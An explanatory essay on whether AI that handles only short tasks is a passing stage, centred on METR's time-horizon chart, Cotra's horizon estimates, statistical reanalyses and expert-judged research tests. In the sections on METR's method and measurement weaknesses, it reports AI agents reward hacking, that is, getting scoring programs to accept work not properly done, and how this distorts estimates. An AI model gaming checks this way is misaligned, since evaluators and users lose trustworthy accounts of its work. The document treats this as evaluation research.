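# Is short-horizon-only AI a lasting state or a brief transition?

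## Short-horizon AI and the question of how long it will last

Short-horizon-only AI does short or quickly checked tasks well and cheaply, but people cannot rely on it for long tasks or for tasks whose success becomes clear only late. The AI agents of 2026, which are language models with tools that let them act on a computer over many steps, roughly fit this description. An agent can fix a bug in a program, and a test suite (a set of automatic checks on the program's behaviour) will show within minutes whether the fix works. Launching a new product, by contrast, may take a company a year. The people involved work out what the product should be while building it, and they learn whether they chose well when sales figures arrive, long after most of the choices.

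The short-horizon period is the time during which AI can do short tasks, such as fixing a bug, but not long ones, such as launching a product. During this period, people do the long work themselves or coordinate it while AI does pieces of it. Some researchers and forecasters think the period will end in a few years, because the length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially. Others think people will keep the long work for decades. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "long" means.

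### Three clocks

A "long task" can be long by any of three separate measures, which are how long it would take a person, how long the machine runs, and how long it takes to learn whether the work succeeded.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, publishes a well-known chart of the task lengths AI can handle. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of its estimates, the chart does not show how long an agent can work unattended, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up, so a two-hour task may occupy an agent for well under an hour.

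An agent's running time can also be much longer than the task length. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row might run for days, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

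The feedback horizon is the delay between an action and the signal that shows whether it was right, and it can be much shorter or longer than the task itself. A mathematician may need months to write a formal proof that a proof-checking program verifies in seconds. A venture capitalist may study a start-up for a few days and then wait years to find out whether the investment was sound. The product launch takes a long time and its feedback is also slow, so it is a natural example of work that AI cannot yet do, but it is hard to tell from it whether the obstacle is the length of the task or the wait for feedback.

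The feedback horizon matters because of how companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. That choice is a judgment task, which only experts can assess, often slowly and with disagreement, whereas the bug fix is an automatically scored task.

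METR's chart tracks task length, but the feedback horizon stays close to zero because the tasks have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. An AI could therefore score very high on the chart and still be unreliable at picking start-ups.

### What a time horizon is

An AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. To measure task length, METR contracts skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. For some tasks it uses expert estimates instead. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which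 the curve crosses 50%.

The 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, often by a lot. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic produced in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, about the longest METR's tasks could then measure, and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. The 80% figure matters more to someone who has to check or redo every failure, and in many jobs even an 80% success rate would be poor. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

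A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks from 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

In March 2025, METR's first paper estimated that the longest time horizon among AI models was doubling about every seven months. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information's report of those results, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a longest task of about one human working week.

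METR gives reasons not to conclude from its measurements that AI can now do a week of anybody's job. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so a two-hour task on its scale may take much less time for someone who already knows the project. Its tasks come mainly from software-related fields, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. And most jobs do not consist of well-specified problems. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the tests leave out how one task at work runs into another, how the goal can change halfway through, and how people may not agree at the end on whether the job was done well.

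### Where the question comes from

The idea that AI might master short tasks long before long ones is older than the chart. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when companies could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. She compared the computation that training would need with the computation that animal brains and evolution have used. The cost of training depended heavily on a quantity she called effective horizon length.

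Effective horizon length is how much a model must do or process to get one useful unit of training feedback. Training consists of many small changes to a model, and the developer needs some sign of whether each one helped. That sign comes after one word if the model is learning to predict the next word, but if it is learning to run a company, the developer might have to watch it run one for a year. Cotra measured this length in subjective seconds, which count the model's activity at roughly human speed, so a subjective year might take a fast computer only hours.

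It is close to the feedback horizon, but the two can differ. Cotra pointed out that an agent may need to act only at the start of an episode, after which the consequences "take their own course" until someone can score the result. The wait may then be long while the amount of computation stays small, because simulating the world usually takes less computation than running the agent. When the consequences play out in a real market, though, more computation can't shorten the wait.

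She called effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years. She divided this range into three cases and estimated for each how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

| Case | Median effective horizon length | Upper end of range | Median training computation |
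|---|---|---|---|
| Short | about 32 seconds | about 17 minutes | about 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | about 8.8 hours | about 1.7 weeks | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | about 1 year | about 32 years | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

Long-horizon training needs about ten million times the computation of short-horizon training. If short-horizon training were enough for transformative work, AI that can do such work would come much sooner.

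She took the long case seriously because she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She guessed that evolution had shaped that ability over generations that each lasted months or years, and that training might need similarly long trials to distinguish a good learner from a slightly better one. But she also listed ways to shorten the horizon. For example, a human supervisor can reward steps that are likely to help later, much as adults praise children for doing homework.

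Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, that a million tries at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task. But a model that has learned to write a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly, without ever practising essays. According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers of Cotra's report disagreed most about whether the most important human work can be broken up this way, and some thought she had made training look too expensive. Averaged over all its cases, the report gave transformative AI a probability of about 50% by 2055.

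Cotra also described something like the short-horizon period before it arrived. She thought models trained only on short-horizon problems could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people did in 2020. She had in mind customer service calls, routine code, scheduling and copy-editing, which come in brief and fairly repetitive chunks. She did not think such a model would be transformative on its own.

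Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later critique that found Cotra's report had underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow each year. Cotra has since moved to METR, and her forecasts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite that uncertainty, she judged her January forecast much too conservative.

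### The two positions

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that growing task length will soon end the short-horizon period. The group, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published it when AI could complete coding tasks of about 15 to 60 minutes. It observes that people do not seem to have horizons in the way AI does, since a good coder can write both short and long programs and a bad coder can write neither. On this account, people use a limited set of abilities, such as memory, planning and learning new skills, to treat a long project as a series of smaller ones. An AI with those abilities would not have to learn year-long tasks separately from month-long ones, so each doubling of task length would come more easily than the last and the trend would bend upwards. The group adds that AI companies only recently began to train for long tasks on purpose, and that the effort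 seems to be working. It also admits that the trend may hold only for coding and that nobody knows what horizon would match a human coder.

The opposing position is that long tasks will remain human work for decades because they need skills that the benchmarks do not test and the training does not teach. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart shows almost nothing about broad automation because its tasks involve no other people or agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in very few of them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* goes further and treats METR's original study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. On training, AI Futures Project itself points out that founding a company or leading a political campaign takes years, so no developer can have a model practise that a billion times a day.

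These criticisms do not by themselves show that short-horizon AI will last for decades. A trend that overstates what AI can do may still be rising quickly, and Naam (2026) concedes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap between a benchmark and real work is only seven doublings. For short-horizon AI to last, either growth on real work must also be slow, as he argues it is, or some part of long work must resist training however long the time horizon gets. The main dispute is whether skill that a model learns where feedback is quick carries over to work where feedback is slow. The first position looks strong if a launch is mostly many tasks like the bug fix, plus the planning that connects them, but the chart is much less informative if a launch depends on a few judgments that no one can score for a year.

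### What would count as lasting

Short-horizon-only AI can reasonably be called lasting if people could plan a career around it. It would be a brief transition if it ended before a student entering university today graduated, and lasting if it were still there in twenty years, even if it ended eventually.

How long short-horizon AI lasts depends on AI's current time horizon, the horizon at which broad automation begins, and the speed of growth between them. None of these is settled. Benchmarks suggest a current horizon of a working week, but company data suggest a much shorter one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and Naam puts the 80% time horizon on such work at about 16 minutes.

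METR chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as the end point in its original paper. AI Futures Project quotes its two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people who are given a month for the same task could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. Also, new employees take about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as they do. The choice is still a guess. One expert whom AI Futures Project consulted thought an AI would need a horizon of about six weeks to match human coders, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. AI Futures Project's own forecaster gave an interval that ran to 1,200 years, because he was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real ones.

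Growth rates vary less, but a change in them has a large effect over several doublings. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending. A plateau, a long period in which the time horizon on real work hardly grows, would be a much more serious interruption than this slowdown.

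The short-horizon period would not end the day a model reached a sufficient time horizon, because firms would still have to hand over the work. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May 2026 piece in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that a new record on METR's chart will not by itself persuade them to do so. The economy could also change a great deal before AI masters long tasks. Cotra allowed that people might find ways around a model's weakness on long tasks and still get enough value from it for the result to count as transformative. In that case, the short-horizon period could bring very fast growth while people remained in charge of the launch.

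## Benchmark measurements of task length

METR's chart is the main evidence that the short-horizon period will end soon, but each point on it is an estimate. An error in the human completion times or a poor choice of curve can change an estimated time horizon by hours, even if the agent's results stay the same.

### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

METR wanted to compare models as different in ability as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. No single benchmark covered that range, so METR's first paper combined three, as Second Thoughts explains. One consisted of 66 single steps in a software developer's work, each of which takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains problems on which most human experts can make progress if given a full eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale by how long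 they take people, assuming that an hour-long task is harder than a one-minute task.

METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agent and asks them to work as fast as they can. The testers average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the first paper, METR paid testers extra for speed or success, and they could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time.

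METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Typically about four people attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

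To test a model, METR combines it with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR chooses the scaffold and fixes obvious problems on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, for a total of about a thousand runs, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Some apparent successes are reward hacks, in which the model gets the program to accept a result without doing the task properly. METR looks for these by hand, with language models and with keyword searches, and several people review the suspicious runs before it settles the scores.

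METR then fits a curve for each agent. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when the chance of success is 50% and positive when it is higher. A more able agent has a larger α, and an agent whose success falls off quickly on longer tasks has a larger β. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two.

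As a small invented example, suppose an agent attempts four tasks six times each.

| Task length | Successful runs out of six | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 84% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 64% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 36% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 16% |

With t in hours, the best-fitting curve has α and β both at about 0.56. The log-odds are zero when log₂(t) is 1, so the agent's 50% time horizon is two hours, although the agent never attempted a two-hour task. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39. The curve reaches that value at about 22 minutes, so the 80% time horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a steeper curve, the two horizons would be closer together.

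Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR's calculation therefore gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that a dozen variations on one problem do not count as a dozen separate tests.

### The series since 2025

In the March 2025 paper that reported the seven-month doubling time, METR also tried other shapes for the trend. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. METR rejects an S-shaped trend, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

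In January 2026, METR replaced the first set of tasks with a larger one. It added 73 tasks, revised 53 and removed 15. Most of the revised and removed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to Inspect, testing software that the UK AI Security Institute developed.

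Kinniment and colleagues introduced the suite of 20 November 2026, which adds much longer tasks. The table's figures for this suite come from Faisal.

| Suite | Tasks | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 14 | 196 days (about 7 months) since 2019; 165 days since 2023; 109 days since 2024 |
| January 2026 | 228 | 31 | 196 days since 2019, using old estimates for the earliest models; 131 days since 2023; 89 days since 2024 |
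| November 2026 | not reported | includes much longer tasks | about 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

The tasks METR added in January made growth since 2023 look faster, mainly because they lowered the estimates for early models and raised them for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so each update can slightly change what the chart measures.

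The doubling time depends even more on the starting date. On the January suite, it is about six and a half months if the series starts in 2019 and about three months if it starts in 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months is longer than the January figure for the period since 2024, but this does not show that growth has slowed, because the two suites contain different tasks and the press accounts do not give the years the November figure covers.

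The next table lists individual models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January suite, except GPT-2's, which comes from the original suite.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
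| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 hours to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours or more | above the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week, as reported | not reported |

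The January values for recent models are a little too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it in March lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

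The estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, needs more caution because neither Faisal nor Newsroom America gives an interval for it or says whether it is for a 50% or 80% success rate. A working week would be about two and a half times Claude Mythos Preview's result at METR's usual 50%, or about ten times that model's four hours at 80%.

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made another estimate of about the same size. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This fits the reported working week but adds little independent support, because it assumes that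 the link between the index and METR's horizons in earlier models still holds. Naam describes the estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* but rejects it as a guide to real work.

In May 2026, METR's series had no time horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

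### Why the newest readings are the weakest

To find an agent's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. The best models of 2026 passed nearly everything, so METR could be fairly confident that their horizons were long but had little evidence of how long. Doubling the number of long tasks in the January suite helped for a while, lowering the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

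Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the January suite, and the upper end of its interval was more than five times the estimate. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" and urged people to take that warning literally. Lee points out that the estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and that no one could tell from the data whether progress had really accelerated or the result was a statistical accident. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the January suite "nearly saturated", and by May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

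A few tasks can also lower a model's measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet received a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted logistic curve down. The suite had only six tasks in that range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The model may have been weak at cybersecurity more than at long tasks, but the curve cannot distinguish the two.

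More long tasks would fix this, but they take a lot of work to make. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that researchers spent several person-years gathering an incomplete set of human completion times for RE-Bench and HCAST, the collection that supplied all the tasks METR added in January. The commenter expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length.

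METR has mostly dealt with the cost by estimating task lengths. People had timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite, and the rest were estimated. According to Faisal, METR acknowledges in its November report that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates too. So the new suite has tasks long enough to test the best models, but nobody has checked how long most of them take. If experts tend to guess too high for work that lasts weeks, the top of the chart will rise too quickly, and if they guess too low, the chart will hide real growth.

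Cheating is another problem, because it can affect the long tasks that the highest time-horizon estimates depend on. In the worked example, the agent failed five of its six runs on the 16-hour task. Suppose three of those failures were reward hacks, which METR had scored as zero. Counting them as successes would change only three of the 24 results but raise the 50% time horizon from 2 hours to about 15. The curve would also be much flatter, so the 80% horizon would fall from 22 minutes to about 5.

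METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how cheating was scored. That is a range from less than two days' work to more than six working weeks, so the test gives little information about how long a task the model can do. Scoring every cheating run as a failure can make a model look worse than it is because, as *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out, a model might cheat on a task it could have solved honestly.

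The software around the model matters less. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new testing systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's went from 289 to 270. Of the five models METR compared, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a significant difference, and both did better on the old system. These changes are small compared with the intervals in the table.

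### What the reanalyses change

METR publishes its data, and several outsiders have fitted their own curves to it. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks in the January suite. They still measured AI ability in human time but dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Instead they used a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in one place and flat in another, with the same shape for every AI model. A more elaborate version also estimates the difficulty of each task using item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together.

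They fitted each method to four-fifths of the data and used it to predict the rest, and their curves predicted better than METR's. Even a much simpler change, giving every model the same β, beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. A shared β also makes an extreme estimate less likely, because a few odd results on long tasks can no longer flatten one model's curve by themselves, as they did in the worked example.

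Overall, the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. The one large exception is the range from about 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

The time horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 in 2023 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). About three of those doublings came below 30 minutes, where small improvements could produce large gains in the measured horizon, so growth over this period probably looks faster than it was.

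The flat stretch cannot explain the growth after early 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their method does not use release dates. But their data end with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and another flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks of several weeks. They recommend showing a plot of human time against AI difficulty with any time horizon, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

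*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty in the calculation widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

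The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth between models stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. The analysis is a forum post whose code was written almost entirely by an AI system, so it carries less weight than Nguyen and Fithian's work, but its main result is consistent with the arithmetic.

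Changing the curve has a similarly small effect on the growth rate. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, by guyko81, compares METR's logistic curve with alternatives including isotonic regression, which assumes only that success does not rise as tasks get longer. Isotonic regression predicted unseen results slightly better than the logistic curve and gave a doubling time of 130 days for the 50% horizon, against 121 days. For the 80% horizon, isotonic regression gave the shorter doubling time, 111 days against 121.

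Estimates of how long the short-horizon period will last are therefore much less sensitive to errors in the measured horizons than to errors in their growth rate. A factor of 2.3 in the measured horizon is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months if horizons double every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is instead seven months, every remaining stage takes nearly twice as long.

The reanalyses give less reason to expect the slope to stay the same. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that a steady exponential and trends that bend upwards fit the data about equally well. METR's early test of trend shapes does not contradict this, because it compared the exponential with very different curves, such as a straight line in hours. A gentle bend is much harder to detect with a few dozen models, each measured with a wide interval, so a moderate slowdown could take a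 year or more to show up in the chart.

### Disputes over the tasks and the 50% bar

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, made an early case against METR's chart. The post praised the care that METR took over its tasks. One of them asks for code to match payments that arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. Its description is 3,000 words long, and the human time in METR's data is 23 hours 37 minutes. Marcus objected to using human time to measure difficulty, and to defining a model's ability by the length of task it gets right only half the time.

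Tasks that take people a long time are not always hard for machines. A person may need an hour to multiply two very long numbers, which a computer can do almost instantly. But Nguyen and Fithian found that human time and machine difficulty mostly rise together on METR's own tasks, so human time is a reasonable scale for this test once one allows for the flat stretch. The finding does not extend to other kinds of work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels.

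The 50% success threshold is easier to defend as a way to measure progress than as a standard for useful work, because a fitted curve is most reliable near its middle, where the agent passes some tasks and fails others. METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, and guyko81's calculations agree. If that holds, a stricter threshold delays each milestone by a fixed amount of time. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. That is a lag of two doublings, or about seven months at the reported November rate. Witkin is right that the 80% chart looks much more modest, but at the same growth rate the 80% horizon would still reach any given length before long.

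An 80% success rate at a given task length can refer to a task of average difficulty for that length or to one chosen at random, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out. An agent that nearly always passes the average task has little to gain from unusually easy tasks and a lot to lose on unusually hard ones, so its horizon is shorter for random tasks, by about a factor of ten according to the post. The post's claim that METR's method roughly matches the average task is doubtful, because METR fits its curve to the results of all its tasks together, and Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon as an average over tasks. Success on a random task is the better guide for employers, who can't choose only tasks of average difficulty.

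Witkin's larger complaint is that the suite's tasks differ from real work. A program has to score every result, so METR must fix the format of the solution in advance, which leaves less room for open-ended work or sensible value judgments. Few of the tasks require the agent to make good use of a limited resource, such as money or computing time. Witkin acknowledges that METR's paper lists these differences. The paper also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the differences matter.

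He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's description of its testers suggests they are not typical workers. If they are unusually fast, METR's tasks look shorter than they would for most professionals, and the models' horizons come out too low. But the testers' unfamiliarity with each project has a larger effect in the opposite direction, making the horizons too high. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the particular field could be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Either error would shift the whole chart without changing its slope, unless the error grows or shrinks with task length.

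Naam's own criticism is harder for METR to answer with statistics. A benchmark that must score every run automatically will tend to collect clear-cut tasks, even within computer science, and refitting the curve cannot correct for the tasks this leaves out. The chart therefore cannot show whether AI improves on messy work as fast as it does on METR's tasks. METR added some tasks that require judgment to its November suite, but they are still too few to settle the question.

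## Tests on open-ended work

AI agents can already do some work that would take a person weeks, if a program can check the result. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) cites MirrorCode, a benchmark it built with the research institute Epoch AI. Agents in MirrorCode have to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original source code. But METR also found that agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. Some of its evidence came from eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

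If agents can rebuild a large program but make poor strategic decisions, the short-horizon period could continue past any particular record on METR's chart. Whether it does depends on how far skill on automatically scored tasks carries over to work that only experts can judge. Researchers have tested this by giving agents open-ended work and asking experts to assess the results.

### METR's judgment tasks

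In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and whether a high score would mean anything. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

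The newest models were still better at designing evaluations than their predecessors. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. Both could be true if the bar is competence and METR's researchers only use designs that are more than competent, but Newsroom America does not define the bar. The best models appear to be near METR's standard, but its staff would still not use their designs.

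Nobody can turn verbal ratings like these into a doubling time. Over roughly the same year, the longest time horizon on METR's automatically scored tasks rose from about five hours to a reported working week. Evaluation design improved too, but going from clearly below the bar to just above it could be most of the progress needed for a useful design or only the easy part.

Models could also design better evaluations without having better judgment. Designing an evaluation involves writing code and knowing what others have already tested, and models have improved at both. Scoring a philosophical argument depends much less on these skills, so it is closer to a test of judgment alone. Models still did worse than people at this, and Newsroom America gives no earlier score to show whether the gap is shrinking.

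Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts can rate only a limited number of designs, and they may become harder to impress as they get used to good AI work. If so, a model could improve while its ratings stayed the same.

### Research questions without a published answer

A research project is a more complete test than a single design, because the agent has to choose an approach, run the experiments and decide what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results of both projects. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6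 Sol and got a similar outcome.

Two projects are too few to give a success rate. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The original authors know their questions better than anyone else, but they may judge an approach unlike their own too harshly. The study is more informative about where the agents fell short. The agents could build and run what the projects needed, so their failure is hard to attribute to coding ability, which is most of what METR's chart measures.

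The study is also difficult to repeat. Unpublished questions are useful because a model cannot have read the answers, but publication removes that advantage. Researchers would need new questions to test the next generation of models, and could not be sure these were as hard as the old ones.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

A program can score some open-ended work. For example, nobody knows in advance how to train a language model faster, but a program can time the training. In July, METR (2026) used a problem of this kind to test a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

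The measure is based on the assumption that agents do well with a small budget and then run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches may pick faster than a person at first, but it soon runs out of apples. A second run by the same agent would reach the same branches, so doubling the budget wouldn't double the number of apples picked.

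The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

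METR then ran agents six times, using five models, starting from an already highly optimized version of the program. Each run cost around $10,000, most of it for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR retested their final programs, the gains turned out to be random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

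METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would produce a speed-up of about 4%. The best agent achieved less than half that for the same amount. An agent with a horizon of $3,300 matched people up to a gain of about 1.3%, but further spending on it produced very little. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at $250,000, so the agents' contribution was tiny by comparison.

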